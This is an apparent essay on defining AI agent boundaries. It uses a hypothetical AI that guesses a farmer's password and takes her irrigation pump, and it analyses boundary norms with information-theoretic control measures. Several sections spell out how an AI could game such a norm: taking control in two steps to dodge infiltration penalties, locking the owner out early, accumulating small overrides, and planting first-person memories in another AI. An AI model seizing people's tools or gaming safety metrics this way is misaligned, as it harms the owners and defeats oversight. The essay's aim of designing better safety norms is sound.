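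Reinforcement learning, the study of agents that learn from rewards by trial and error, conventionally uses a much stricter standard. According to *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter of Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto's textbook, anything the agent can't change at will is outside the agent. The boundary is "the limit of the agent's absolute control", so a robot's motors and a person's muscles belong to the environment.

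An agent defined this way hardly grows when it picks up a hammer. Pumps jam and power supplies fail, so Bea's pump would stay outside the AI, but so would the farm's own pumps. This standard excludes her pump only by making the AI's self too small to be of much use in a boundary norm.

The chapter also places the calculation of rewards outside the agent, even when it happens inside the agent's physical body. The reward defines the task, so the agent must not be able to change it at will. This is a small precedent for how a boundary norm might treat the pump. A designer would decide that the pump has to stay outside the agent and then try to keep it beyond the agent's control.

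In *The Computational Boundary of a “Self”*, the biologist Michael Levin (2019) places the edge of a self at the limit, in space and time, of the events that "it can measure, model, and try to affect". He calls the region inside this edge a cognitive light cone. A tick has a tiny one because it senses and affects only what is next to it and remembers little. A dog has a longer memory, but Levin thinks nobody could get it to care about what will happen several miles away or in two weeks. Humans can plan decades ahead, and some are troubled by the eventual death of the sun.

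Such a self can grow without gaining control of anything, because an agent only has to try to affect an event. Better sensors, a longer memory, more accurate predictions or more ambitious goals can all enlarge it. If the AI is monitoring water use throughout the valley and trying to take control of every pump, Bea's pump is in its light cone before it has her password. Levin sets no upper limit on the size of a self and expects engineered selves much larger than human ones. A self can also shrink, and he thinks this happens when a cell turns cancerous and stops working for the body.

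But a dog can be concerned with a postman without the postman being part of the dog. In his paper, Levin also describes a self as consisting of the parts that work together towards its goals, which avoids this result. By that criterion, Bea's pump is at first only something the AI is trying to influence, and it becomes part of the AI when it starts working towards the AI's goals. Levin allows selves to overlap, so the pump could serve Bea's goals as well. He judges definitions by whether they help scientists predict and control what they study, and he doesn't derive anyone's rights from them.

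A third approach defines an agent by its importance to the future. *Detecting agents and subagents*, a post about recognising dangerous AI, defines the agent as whatever part of the world, at a given moment, it would be most valuable to know about or change. A commenter objected that this was really a definition of powerful things, and suggested instead measuring a system's agency by how well good models of it predict its behaviour in terms of its high-level effects on the world. The commenter acknowledged that this measure also rises with power, since "Giving someone an army increases their agency", and was unsure whether that was desirable.

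Armies are a difficult case for any definition based on control, because soldiers are people with boundaries of their own. tsvibt (2022), a pseudonymous writer on AI alignment, uses an army to illustrate how control passes down a chain, from a general to a commander to the privates, and distinguishes this kind of command from a request to a free person, who can refuse. Mutual information doesn't reflect this distinction unless somebody refuses. If Bea follows the AI's watering advice every morning because she finds it sensible, her actions may share as much information with the AI's messages as a valve's movements share with the AI's commands. By MAVRIC's definition, Bea could then be part of the AI. To exclude her, the definition would have to depend on what she would do if she disagreed.

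tsvibt also observes that control isn't conserved. Two people who throw rocks at the same window at the same moment both cause it to break. So the AI can gain control of Bea's pump without her losing any, at least until they send it different commands.

### Control, need, identification and right

An agent can control a thing, need it, identify with it or have a right to it. All four are usually true of a person's own hand, which may be why control seems a natural way to define a self.

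Controlling the pump is different from needing it, having a right to it, or identifying with it. When Bea's phone battery dies, she loses control of the pump, but her crops need it as much as before and nobody else gains a right to it. If she later sells the land with the pump on it and the buyer forgets to change the password, she still controls a pump that she neither needs nor has any right to. Bea may never have identified with the pump at all, while the man who built it might still think of it as his long after he sold it to her. And if the AI guesses the password while the farm has plenty of water, it gains control of a pump that neither it nor the farm needs.

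How a self grows depends on which of these relations defines it. If an agent includes whatever it needs, it grows as it becomes more dependent. An AI would then include the power station that supplies its data centre, even if it had no influence over the station. If an agent includes whatever it identifies with, it can grow just by changing how it thinks of itself.

Defining the self by rights would suit a boundary norm in one way, because guessing a password wouldn't enlarge the self. But somebody would first have to determine who has a right to what, and defining the self would then add very little.

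### Which part of an AI system is in control?

An AI agent built on a language model has several parts that could count as the agent. Its weights are the numbers the model learned in training, and many copies can run on the same weights at once. Each running copy, or instance, works from its own context, the text it is currently processing. Many instances can share a persona, a character with a typical way of behaving. Developers may also connect an instance to external memory and tools such as a web browser or a pump controller.

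MAVRIC's formula can't identify the agent, because it takes the source of the commands as an input. In the test with two arms, it picked out the left or right arm in the same video depending on which arm's commands the experimenters supplied.

If the agent is a single instance, then by the control criterion it includes any memory files it can rewrite, any tools that reliably respond to it, and any other instances it can start, instruct and stop. It usually can't change its own weights, so they fall outside it, even though it needs them to run. Another instance with the same weights may behave very similarly, but it is a separate self unless it responds to the first instance's commands.

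If the agent is instead the weights together with every instance that runs on them, it grows much faster. When one instance learns Bea's password, her pump becomes part of the whole agent, even if the other instances have no information about her. So a designer who wants to limit how far an AI's control extends must first decide which instances to count as part of that AI.

Yoshizawa and Kanai (2026), in *Functional Selves and AI Welfare*, propose an account that depends much less on control. In their account, a self consists of self-attribution, autobiographical memory, a self-model with beliefs, and goals with evaluations, provided these work together to guide what the system does. Self-attribution makes the rest the agent's own, because the system treats a memory as a record of something it did or a goal as something it wants. Even a fictional history counts if the system holds it as its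 own past. They locate most of the autobiographical memory in the context and external memory. Replacing the model would therefore leave much of the self's content in place but could change how the system uses it.

This functional self grows by acquiring memories and commitments. If an AI copied itself to a new server, it would gain control of the server, but Yoshizawa and Kanai would say that the same functional self now existed twice, as long as its contents and their roles stayed the same. They would still treat the two copies as separate candidates for moral concern. Learning Bea's password wouldn't make her pump part of the AI's functional self, although a commitment to keep running the pump might become part of it.

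Yoshizawa and Kanai cite evidence that an AI's own account of where it ends may be unreliable. In *The Artificial Self* (2026), Douglas and colleagues studied alternative boundaries for an AI's identity and showed that the way people frame that identity can influence both its behaviour and its reports about itself. The AI might therefore describe its boundary differently if an operator told it that it was the valley's irrigation system than if the operator called it a program running on one farm. The framing might also affect how it treated Bea's pump, even if its permissions were the same.

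### Does the observer decide how large an agent is?

Critics can object that defining a self by control depends on the observer's choice of threshold and unit of analysis. Abel and colleagues point out that an observer could draw the boundary of a learning program around its whole neural network and its random-number generator, or around only the last few layers of the network. They argue that whether a system is the source of its own actions also depends on which causal variables the observer uses to describe it. Even the difference between agent and environment can depend on labelling. In the formal framework of *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment* (2025), swapping the labels for actions and observations turns every agent into an environment and vice versa.

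In their chapter, Sutton and Barto say that the boundary between an agent and its environment can go in different places for different purposes. One exercise uses the example of a driver, whose actions could be movements of the steering wheel and pedals, the forces that turn the tyres, muscle twitches, or decisions about where to go. Students have to consider whether there is any fundamental reason to prefer one of these.

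Observers can agree about changes in control even if they disagree about where the self ends, so control isn't just a matter of opinion. If they use the same variables and the same test, they can compare an object's score before and after an event. When the robot in the earlier example picks up the hammer, the hammer's score rises from zero to one bit. Observers with thresholds of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9 bits will all say that the hammer has joined the body. They will disagree about whether the rope has joined too, but they can agree that it responds more than it did when it lay on the floor. Researchers can also track such changes for a whole agent, for example with empowerment, a measure of how much an agent's actions can influence what it later observes.

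This reply works only if the variables capture the control that matters. tsvibt imagines a weak air conditioner in a room with a powerful furnace. The air conditioner barely affects the temperature but makes the furnace work noticeably harder, so an observer who recorded only the temperature would miss most of its influence. Similarly, suppose the AI decides when Bea's pump runs but always delivers the same amount of water each day. A record of daily totals would show no control, even if she needed the water in the morning and got it at midnight. An AI whose growth people want to limit therefore shouldn't choose the variables.

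Even a well-chosen measure leaves out how the AI gained control. The pump's score rises by the same amount whether Bea gave the AI her password or the AI guessed it.

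## What does the norm still forbid once a person's tool is under the agent's control?

Suppose the AI has guessed Bea's password and changed it, so that it now runs her pump as reliably as it runs the farm's own. Its designer told it to respect other agents' boundaries and to count whatever it controls as part of itself. Each instruction sounds reasonable, but together they seem to let the AI do as it likes with the pump, because the pump now counts as part of the AI.

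1. An agent must not cross another agent's boundary without that agent's agreement.
2. An agent's boundary encloses whatever the agent controls above some threshold, and nothing else.
3. The boundaries that count are the ones that exist when the agent acts.
4. The AI now controls the pump, and Bea doesn't.
5. So the pump lies inside the AI's boundary and outside Bea's, and the norm doesn't forbid the AI to switch it off.

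The conclusion follows from the premises, and most of the norm still applies. The AI still mustn't drug Bea, break into her phone or seize the tractor she drives herself. But it may switch off the pump, dismantle it or sell it. If the norm protects AI systems as well as people, it now even forbids Bea to open the pump's casing and disconnect the radio, because that would cross the AI's boundary.

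In *Being nicer than Clippy*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith examines a picture of AI risk in which he finds only two things that could make a boundary bind, hard power and ethics. Bea's password was hard power, and people want a norm for the cases where passwords fail. But if control defines the boundary, ethics protects only what hard power already protects, so Bea loses that protection as soon as her password fails, which is when she needs it. Carlsmith describes boundaries as dividing the world into spheres "properly owned or controlled" by different agents. Bea both owns and controls her pump until the AI has the password. After that, she owns it and the AI controls it, so the boundary depends on which of the two counts. The word "properly" suggests that control gained by guessing a password wouldn't count, but then we would need a standard other than control to decide what is proper.

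One way to avoid this problem is to reject control as the mark of a self. Sutton and Barto's standard of absolute control does this in effect, since almost nothing meets it. The philosopher Jakob Hohwy sets similarly narrow boundaries for the mind, from the sensory receptors to, mainly, the spinal cord. With boundaries this narrow, the pump could never become part of the AI, but it would never have been part of Bea either.

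### A pump with two operators

In the argument, control is all or nothing, but real takeovers often pass through a stage in which both parties have some control. The following model illustrates that stage with a hypothetical pump and invented numbers.

At each tick of a clock, Bea and the AI each toss a fair coin to decide whether to send the pump the command "on" or "off". They use coins so that the weather can't make their commands agree. The pump follows the AI's command with probability $q$ and Bea's otherwise, and nobody knows beforehand which it will be. The pump responds only to Bea when $q$ is 0 and only to the AI when $q$ is 1.

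The pump does what the AI commanded whenever it follows the AI, and also half the time when it follows Bea, because her coin happens to agree. That makes a probability of $(1+q)/2$. By the same reasoning, it goes against Bea's command with probability $q/2$. The mutual information between each party's command and the pump's behaviour is therefore

$$C_{\text{AI}} = 1 - H\!\left(\tfrac{1+q}{2}\right), \qquad C_{\text{Bea}} = 1 - H\!\left(\tfrac{q}{2}\right).$$

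Here $H(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$ is the binary entropy, which measures uncertainty about an event of probability $p$. It is zero when the outcome is certain and one bit when the odds are even.

Yang and colleagues used this kind of score to find a robot's body. The score also equals each party's empowerment over one tick. *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence* (2026) defines empowerment as the most mutual information an agent can achieve between its actions and the resulting state. Perfect control over $N$ equally likely states gives $\log_2 N$ bits, so complete control of a pump, which has two states, gives one bit.

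Infiltration, the information that bypasses Bea's perceptions, takes one more step. Suppose the pump counts as part of her active boundary, as her fingers do. An observer who knows only her command is uncertain about the pump by $H(q/2)$ bits. If the observer also learns the AI's command, half the time the two commands agree and no uncertainty remains. The other half of the time they differ, and the uncertainty is $H(q)$. What the AI's command adds is the difference:

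$$\text{Infil} = H\!\left(\tfrac{q}{2}\right) - \tfrac{1}{2}H(q).$$

With a threshold of 0.5 bits for belonging to an agent, the results in bits are as follows.

| $q$ | Bea's control | AI's control | Infiltration if the pump stays inside Bea's original boundary | Infiltration if control redraws her boundary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.71 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 0.22 | 0.50 | 0.04 | 0.12 | 0.12, then 0 |
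| 0.5 | 0.19 | 0.19 | 0.31 | 0 |
| 0.78 | 0.04 | 0.50 | 0.58 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Bea loses the pump when $q$ reaches about 0.22. At that point it still does what she commanded 89% of the time, so she might think it has a loose wire. The AI doesn't gain the pump until $q$ reaches about 0.78, and between those two values the pump belongs to neither of them.

If the pump stays inside Bea's original boundary, infiltration rises steadily as the AI takes over, as one would hope. If her boundary instead shifts with control, infiltration rises to 0.12 bits and then drops to zero, because the pump now counts as part of her environment. It stays at zero as the AI's control increases from slight to complete.

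This is worse than a gap in the norm's coverage, because a penalty based on the norm would reward an AI for taking more control. An AI that has reached $q = 0.2$ and is penalized for every bit of infiltration on the redrawn count could escape the penalty by giving the pump back, which means returning to $q = 0$. It could also escape by taking slightly more control, since there is no penalty above $q = 0.22$.

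Even infiltration counted with the original boundary can understate what the AI is doing. The pump's behaviour carries one bit per tick. At $q = 0.22$, Bea's command accounts for 0.50 of that and infiltration for 0.12. The remaining 0.38 is chance, because nobody knows in advance whose command the pump will follow. Now suppose the AI decides beforehand which ticks to override, at the same rate. Bea would notice no difference, but someone who knew the AI's plan and both commands could predict the pump perfectly. The 0.38 bits would then count as infiltration, raising it to 0.50, which is exactly what Bea has lost.

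### How much depends on the threshold?

The 0.5-bit threshold is arbitrary within the model. If an agent needs 0.9 bits of control to count a thing as its own, Bea loses the pump when $q$ is only 0.026, when the pump fails to follow about one command in 77, and the redrawn count never exceeds 0.013 bits. If the threshold is 0.1 bits, she keeps the pump until $q$ is about 0.63, and the count reaches 0.43 bits before it drops.

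With that low threshold, the AI also gains the pump earlier, at about 0.37, so for a while the pump belongs to both the AI and the person. In general, the pump belongs to both for a period if the threshold is below about 0.19 bits, and to neither for a period if it is above. In this model, whether a contested pump belongs to both or neither depends only on the threshold, which somebody chose.

With any threshold above zero, the redrawn count drops to zero before the takeover is complete and stays there. A designer could try to avoid this sudden drop by removing the threshold and letting things belong to agents by degrees. For example, infiltration could be multiplied by the control Bea still has, so that an influence on something half hers counts half as much. The product then rises to a peak of about 0.07 bits near $q = 0.35$ and declines smoothly to zero at $q = 1$. The AI still gets its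 best scores by leaving the pump alone or taking it completely.

### Was the taking itself a crossing?

Most people will first reply that the AI wronged Bea when it guessed her password, because the pump was still hers at the time, even by the control criterion. They can say this and accept every premise of the argument, which concerns only what the AI may do with the pump afterwards. They would add that the AI couldn't have gained control of the pump innocently.

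This is surely right for a sudden seizure. In the model, the AI jumps from $q = 0$ to $q = 1$ in a single tick. If the boundary from just before the jump is the one that counts, the jump adds one full bit of infiltration, which is the maximum. The designer has to specify that this earlier boundary counts, because an AI that recomputes Bea's boundary after each action and then checks for crossings will find none.

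But the AI may keep the pump for years after a seizure that lasts one tick. The norm, as stated, doesn't require the AI to give the pump back, and it doesn't count the dry summers that follow. Davidad's test has a similar feature, so the problem doesn't come only from defining selves by control. In the comments on *Agent membranes/boundaries and formalizing “safety”*, he explains his verdict about encasing an occupied house in concrete. He says people can normally get from one nearby street to another by simple movements, and a model that assumes this predicts badly once the concrete is there. He adds that if the person is already effectively imprisoned, more concrete causes no additional error.

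For the pump, his test depends on what would happen if the AI stopped sending commands. If Bea's password still works and the pump follows her again whenever the AI sends nothing, each of the AI's commands makes a difference to her and could count as a new piercing. If the AI has locked her out, the pump won't respond to her whatever the AI does next, so the AI's later commands are like the extra concrete. An AI that wanted to commit few piercings would therefore have a reason to lock her out early.

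The AI also doesn't have to seize the pump suddenly. Suppose it first moves to $q = 0.23$. Measured against the previous boundary, this is about 0.12 bits of infiltration. On the next tick the pump is no longer Bea's, so the AI can go straight to $q = 1$ without any further infiltration being counted. Taking the pump in two steps therefore counts as about an eighth as much infiltration as taking it in one, whether the designer adds up the infiltration or looks only at the worst tick. Smaller steps wouldn't reduce this further, since infiltration counts on every tick the AI spends below the threshold. The AI gains by getting the pump out of Bea's boundary while its influence is still modest. Since every real boundary leaks a little, a workable norm has to tolerate some infiltration, perhaps as much as 0.12 bits.

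Outside the model, an AI might take over gradually through many kinds of step. It might override Bea's pump on frosty nights to save the pipes, then whenever the river is low, then whenever its own forecast is better than hers. Each override might be defensible alone, but they add up, like the daily saline injections in the comments on Lakin's *boundary violations vs boundary dissolution*. Another reader there described membranes as filters that an agent both maintains and configures, and pointed out that a manipulated agent may configure its own filter to admit harmful things. Bea might likewise switch off the alert for overrides because there are so many of them.

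The United Nations' *Draft Articles on the Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts* (2001) cover this sort of accumulation, in which a state commits a breach through a series of acts "defined in aggregate as wrongful". The breach occurs when the state commits the act that, together with the earlier ones, is enough to make up the wrong, and it then extends back to the first act in the series. By analogy, once the AI's overrides had deprived Bea of her pump, the whole series would count as one taking that began on the first frosty night.

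This is a good answer to the two-step trick, but it requires somebody to have decided beforehand which series of acts are wrongful as a whole. A court can also apply it in retrospect more easily than an AI can in advance, because whether tonight's override begins a breach depends on what the AI does in later months. An AI that plans ahead could at least check its own plan. The rule also works only if someone remembers where Bea's boundary was on the first night, so it is incompatible with the premise that only present boundaries count.

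The reply is weakest where there was no boundary to cross. Bea's pump draws on groundwater that she has relied on for years but never controlled. If the AI drills a deeper well and the water table falls below her pump's intake, it hasn't taken anything that a control criterion placed inside her boundary. Carlsmith describes a much larger case, a law-abiding sect of people who love paperclips. They work harder and coordinate better than everyone else, trade only by fully informed consent, and gradually become more powerful than all other groups combined. Nobody can point to a moment when they crossed a boundary. Carlsmith thinks it would be a catastrophic waste if nearly all reachable resources became paperclips, but he regards that as a very different problem from killing people and taking their things.

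A tool that Bea never locked is a less extreme case. Suppose her pump accepts commands from anyone within radio range, and the neighbours have always left it alone. Critch (2022), in *«Boundaries», Part 1*, suggests a way to argue that the pump still has a boundary. When two parties negotiate, he asks whether a physically strong membrane separates them. If not, he asks whether a social convention protects the membrane, and failing that, whether the parties would have agreed to respect each other's membranes without knowing which side they would be on (behind a "veil of ignorance"). The neighbours' habit of leaving the pump alone could count as such a convention. But then Bea is protected by what the neighbours expect of each other, regardless of how much control she has over the pump.

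### Can the pump be inside both?

The pump may still be part of Bea after it becomes part of the AI. In *How to Knit Your Own Markov Blanket*, Andy Clark argues against Hohwy that the mathematics of blankets picks out "neither a unique nor a stationary boundary" for a living thing. Smaller blankets nest inside larger ones, and a boundary can change over an organism's life. If the pump likewise falls within both the AI's boundary and Bea's, the norm still applies to every command the AI sends it.

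Allowing overlap does help while control is shared. With a threshold of 0.1 bits and $q$ at 0.5, the pump is in both selves, and the AI's commands register as 0.31 bits of infiltration. But this protection lasts only as long as Bea has enough control left. By the time the AI has shut her out, the control criterion no longer places the pump inside her boundary, even if overlap is allowed. Keeping the pump there at $q = 1$ requires giving up the claim that her boundary encloses only what she controls.

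Overlap also gives neither party priority, since Bea's commands to the pump cross the AI's boundary if the AI's commands cross hers. A norm that forbids each of them to use the pump without the other's agreement doesn't determine who may water a field on a hot afternoon when they disagree. If neither may, Bea's crops die even though both have followed the norm.

One participant in the discussion of Lakin's safety post was comfortable with any amount of overlap between membranes. They thought friendships, families, companies and cities all have membranes, and that a proper formalism would sum over the possible membranes, giving most of the weight to individual humans. Another participant asked why not just hardcode the weights. The first replied that this might do as a backstop, but wondered about dogs and about people outside the protected group. A weight in Bea's favour would settle the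 dispute over the pump. But the weight, rather than her membrane, would then protect her, and whoever chose it would need some other basis for deciding what she is owed.

### Persons and tools

Another reply limits the control premise to tools. On this view, a pump can come within an AI's boundary when the AI controls it, but Bea can't, because she has an inside of her own and makes her own decisions. Some restriction like this seems necessary, whatever we conclude about a person who works under an AI's direction. With this restriction, the norm never stops protecting Bea herself.

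The norm doesn't directly protect the irrigation pump, which has no inside to protect, but it does cover some tools indirectly. Suppose Bea is diabetic and the AI gains control of her insulin pump. The control criterion puts the insulin pump on the AI's side of the boundary, but each dose still changes her blood without passing through her perceptions, so it crosses the boundary of her body, even if that is the only boundary she has left. By contrast, when the AI turns off her irrigation, the harm first reaches her when she sees a dry field, which is an ordinary perception.

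Under this reply, what a person can lose depends on whether the tool acts directly on the body, which is an odd place to draw the line. If Bea used a powered wheelchair, an AI that drove it away with her in it would be moving her body, but an AI that drove it out of her reach while she slept would be moving only a chair.

Davidad's test probably handles the wheelchair better. The concrete counts as a piercing because it takes away a person's usual ability to get around, and losing the chair takes away the same ability, although the chair was never part of her. His test protects things people can normally do, so designers could in principle add "can water her own field" to the model of Bea, but he leaves out food sources. Lakin thought membranes might cover food if they extended to property, and a reader objected that his own food belonged to a farmer. Bea is the farmer in the valley, so a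 membrane that included property would protect her crops for her sake, but the people who eat them would have no claim of their own.

### Two criteria instead of one

Bea's situation is less puzzling if one thinks about an ordinary employee. A delivery driver has complete control of a van for eight hours a day, while the company that owns it cannot steer it. Nobody infers that the driver may sell the van, because people use different tests to decide who controls it and who owns it.

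The argument about the pump fails once the same separation is made. A designer can define the AI's self by control and define the boundaries that the norm protects by something else, such as law, custom, the history of who acquired what, or the limits of the body. The pump can then be both part of the AI and inside Bea's protected boundary, and the norm forbids the AI to use it without her agreement. This rejects the premise that an agent's boundary encloses only what it controls, at least when "boundary" means the thing the norm protects. Clark's account of blankets makes this seem less ad hoc, because he observes that which boundary a theorist emphasises depends on what the theorist is trying to explain. The boundary an engineer uses to predict the pump's behaviour, based on what it responds to, can therefore differ from the one a neighbour uses to work out whom to ask before borrowing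 it.

The designer can apply both criteria to both parties. The AI would then have a control-defined extent that includes the pump, and perhaps also a protected boundary that excludes it. Bea can open the casing and disconnect the radio without wronging anyone.

Under *What does davidad want from «boundaries»?*, a reader made a practical case for borrowing the second criterion from existing institutions. The reader distinguished boundaries that most observers would find in the same place from those that people have to choose among several candidates, such as property and municipal limits. Law and custom have already constrained these choices, so developers could build systems that match the boundaries the law now protects without first deriving the correct ones. The reader acknowledged the disadvantage that such boundaries vary wildly from place to place. They can also move. If the AI grows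 to influence the valley's water board, it may be able to change the rules about pumps, and the protected boundary will then still shift with the AI's power, though indirectly.

Under this scheme, control would still be useful as a measure of how large the AI has become. A commenter on *Agent Boundaries Aren't Markov Blankets* worried about a superintelligence that gets its way through the people it persuades, and wanted to map who was acting under whose influence so that observers could notice a "rapidly expanding agent segment" and trace it to its source. When the AI takes over a pump, its measured self grows, and an investigator can use that growth as evidence. The growth doesn't give the AI any new permission.

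### Does anyone hold the single criterion?

The contradiction arises only if both sides use the same criterion, and that criterion is based on control and changes as control changes. Readers may fairly ask whether anyone holds the position this argument attacks.

*Position* (2026) proposes to treat AI as part of its user's self. It holds that Levin's selves grow and shrink depending on the systems they are coupled to, and concludes that sustained use of an AI genuinely enlarges a person. Coupling isn't quite the same as control, but it too can change. If somebody used it to decide what a boundary norm protects, the result for Bea would be much the same as with control, since locking her out of the pump would end her coupling with it.

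Lakin comes closer, defining an agent's boundary by what only that agent can control, so that the boundary moves as control does. In the dialogue with davidad, Lakin adds that other agents are sovereign from one's own perspective only insofar as one lacks information about their internal state. Given a detailed enough brain scan and the ability to simulate it, "the boundaries abstraction falls apart". If the norm depended on that kind of sovereignty, an AI could remove people's protection by understanding them well enough. But Lakin offers this as an aside, and the suggestion that membranes might extend to property points the other way.

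Davidad doesn't hold the single criterion. He agrees with Lakin that he means the boundaries of moral patients, mainly humans, but to some degree also animals, plants and perhaps institutions. He intends people to help build the AI's list of what exists, so the AI wouldn't decide alone who has a boundary. Lakin was replying to Davidad's suggestion that an AI should treat humans as players in a cooperative game even if it models them so well that it would more naturally see them as background characters. On his view, the argument's premise about control fails, but that doesn't require the AI to return a pump it has already locked away, or place the pump inside Bea's boundary to begin with.

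Critch is harder to classify. He wants boundaries that can be flexible over time, and his definition applies to all living systems alike. It uses control only to sort a boundary's features into actions and perceptions, after someone has decided what the boundary is. He says that a boundary shouldn't be entirely a matter of the living system's own judgement, which would stop an AI from declaring the pump to be part of itself. But he describes wars as violations of existing boundaries, followed by the question of what new boundaries, if any, will exist afterwards. New borders often follow the front line. He isn't committed to letting control redraw Bea's boundary, but his formula can be applied to any boundary an engineer specifies, including one that the AI has just moved.

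## What happens to an agent that is absorbed into another?

An AI can also extend its control to things that, unlike Bea's pump, have an inside of their own. It might direct Bea herself, buy the firm that services her pump, or take over a second AI that she uses to plan her watering. Each of these has a boundary before the AI takes control, and may or may not keep it afterward.

### Boundaries inside boundaries

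Most living things are already part of something larger. A cell belongs to an organ, an organ to a body, and a person to a family and perhaps a company. Levin thinks most biological systems contain several selves at different levels, which cooperate and compete. On his account, an inner self can keep its own boundary inside a larger one, but it lasts only as long as it restricts the information that reaches it from its neighbours. This restriction lets it keep states that differ from those of the collective.

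In the comments on *Agent membranes/boundaries and formalizing “safety”*, the participant who accepted overlapping membranes argued that any group of people who act together has an "aggregate meta-membrane", whether the group is a company, a romance, a party or a talk. The membrane's strength depended on how hard the participants worked to preserve it. Another commenter asked about a company whose staff all work remotely, where the only coherent membranes would be a level down, around the employees' bodies.

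If groups have boundaries, protecting a group's boundary can conflict with protecting its members. When one company buys another, the acquired company's boundary may dissolve without harming any employee. A marriage may have a strong boundary even though one spouse wants to leave. The participant recognised part of this problem and wanted the theory to allow for membranes that dissipate without any individual regarding it as a failure. The participant also proposed giving individual humans most of the weight, which would usually settle such cases in the members' favour.

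The critic who imagined Steve's enemy thought groups were more dangerous than this suggests. An AI that does what a group wants has to adopt some preferences about Steve, and Steve has no special say in which ones. There are many ways to combine the wishes of a large population into those of a single entity, and some could let a few fanatics dominate the result. The critic compared this to working out what a man named Dave wants, and said that any reasonable method of doing so leads to the death of every one of Dave's cells. The proposed remedy was to give each person meaningful influence over the preferences an AI adopts about that person, which would protect people whatever groups they belonged to.

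### An employee, a conscript and a cell

Suppose Bea takes a job on the neighbouring farm, where the AI tells her which valves to open. While she works, her hands move as it directs, and a test like MAVRIC's might count them as part of the AI's body. But she knows that the instructions come from someone else, and she decides whether to follow each one. She would refuse to flood a field with people in it, and she can resign. In Critch's terms, her own decision rule still describes what she does.

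A conscript also recognises his orders as orders, but he may go to prison if he refuses them. Unless soldiers physically drag him to the barracks, all influence on him can pass through his perceptions, and he still applies his own decision rule, since he obeys partly because he has considered the threat. Infiltration might therefore be no higher for him than for Bea. To distinguish conscription from employment, an observer would have to know what would happen to each of them if they refused.

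Cells can lose the ability to recognise an outside influence. Gap junctions connect many cells and let small molecules pass directly from the inside of one to the inside of the next. An ordinary chemical signal arrives at receptors on a cell's surface, so the cell can tell that it came from outside. But as Levin explains in *Technological Approach to Mind Everywhere*, a calcium spike that crosses a gap junction carries no mark of its origin. If one cell is injured, its neighbour acquires a kind of false memory of being injured, although the memory is true of the group. *Bioelectric networks* calls this a "partial erasure of individual identity".

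Connected cells can also make decisions as a group. In early embryos, cells on the left and right sides of the body activate different genes. When experimenters interfere with the signals that establish this difference, each side becomes left or right at random, but all the cells on that side adopt the same identity. An observer who drew a boundary around each cell would record heavy infiltration through the gap junctions, while one who drew it around the group would record none.

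Joining a larger whole can still be worthwhile. Nautilus' *The Biologist Blowing Our Minds*, an interview with Levin, discusses a piece cut from a slime mould that could have eaten some nearby food alone but rejoined the rest first. It lost its independence and gained stability, partly because a larger mass is less likely to dry out. After the merger, though, the piece no longer exists as a separate agent that could judge whether joining was worthwhile.

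Two AI instances that exchange labelled messages are like fellow employees, but if they write to a shared memory file without recording who wrote what, they are more like cells joined by gap junctions. If Yoshizawa and Kanai are right about how a system makes a memory its own, the farm's AI might absorb Bea's planning assistant by writing first-person entries into the assistant's memory. The assistant would keep its name and weights, but might report that it had always wanted to save water for the farm.

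### How much influence runs each way

Information theory can measure part of the difference between an employee who can change her employer's mind and one who can only obey. *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment* (Abel et al.) defines an agent as a rule that gives the probability of each possible action after any history of actions and observations, and an environment as a similar rule for the next observation. Two people can therefore be each other's environments if each observes what the other does.

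The measure they start from is directed information, which counts influence in one direction. For $n$ actions $A$ and $n$ observations $O$, it is

$$I(A_{1:n} \to O_{1:n}) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} I(A_{1:i}\,;O_i \mid O_{1:i-1}).$$

At each step, this measures how much the actions so far help to predict the latest observation, beyond what earlier observations already predicted. Abel and his coauthors generalise it so that the actions and observations can come from different stretches of time. If $O_{a:b}$ are the observations from step $a$ to step $b$, and $A_{c:d}$ are the actions from step $c$ to step $d$, then

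$$\text{Empowerment} = \max_{\lambda \in \Lambda} I(A_{c:d} \to O_{a:b}), \qquad \text{Plasticity} = \max_{e \in \mathcal{E}} I(O_{a:b} \to A_{c:d}).$$

Empowerment is the most that any agent $\lambda$ in a set $\Lambda$ could influence what it observes. Plasticity is the most that any environment $e$ in a set $\mathcal{E}$ could influence what a given agent does. If each set has only one member, the two quantities measure how much that agent and that environment actually influence each other.

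For such a pair, the two directions of influence add up exactly. Let $h$ be the earlier history, meaning every observation before step $a$ and every action before step $c$. Once an observer knows $h$, the information that the later observations and actions share is

$$I(A_{c:d}\,;O_{a:b} \mid h) = I(O_{a:b} \to A_{c:d}) + I(A_{c:d} \to O_{a:b}).$$

A convention about who moves first at each step prevents the two terms from counting the same influence twice. The paper calls this a conservation law, but the total can change over time, since two parties who start talking more can both gain influence.

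Since swapping the labels turns an agent into an environment, each side's plasticity equals the other side's empowerment. In the paper's example, Alice and Bob play poker. A player with more chips can make a wider range of bets, so Alice becomes more empowered as her pile grows. Bob can then be more plastic because he has more to respond to.

The paper also proves a limit on the sum of an agent's empowerment $\mathfrak{E}$ and its plasticity $\mathfrak{P}$:

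$$\mathfrak{E} + \mathfrak{P} \le \min\{(b-a)\log|\mathcal{O}|,\ (d-c)\log|\mathcal{A}|\},$$

where $|\mathcal{O}|$ and $|\mathcal{A}|$ are the numbers of possible observations and actions. By the conservation law, the sum is a mutual information, which can't exceed the uncertainty about either sequence. That uncertainty is greatest when every option is equally likely at every step. The printed limit is slightly too low, because a stretch of time that includes both its first and last steps contains $b-a+1$ steps. Otherwise the limit for a single step would be zero, although one command to a switch can carry a bit.

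Abel and his coauthors illustrate the trade-off with a mouse in a corridor of rooms, each with a light and a lever. At one end, the lever does nothing and the light changes at random, so the mouse can only react to it. At the other end, the lever controls the light completely, so the mouse learns nothing new by watching it. In the rooms between, the mouse has some control over the light and can still learn something by watching it.

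Suppose that at each of ten steps the AI tosses a coin to choose "open" or "close", and Bea then turns a valve one way or the other. If the steps are counted properly, the limit on their combined influence is ten bits. If Bea always obeys, the AI has ten bits of influence over her and she has none over it. If the AI follows her choices half the time, each might have about five. So an AI that fully determines what Bea does with the valves can't also be corrected by what she does with them, at least during the same period.

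Agents may also have a reason to seek this kind of control. *The Conditions of Physical Embodiment Enable Generalization and Care* (2025) argues that greater empowerment should, on average, help an agent maintain itself and avoid death. By the mirror result, an agent that gains influence makes its surroundings, which may include people, respond to it more.

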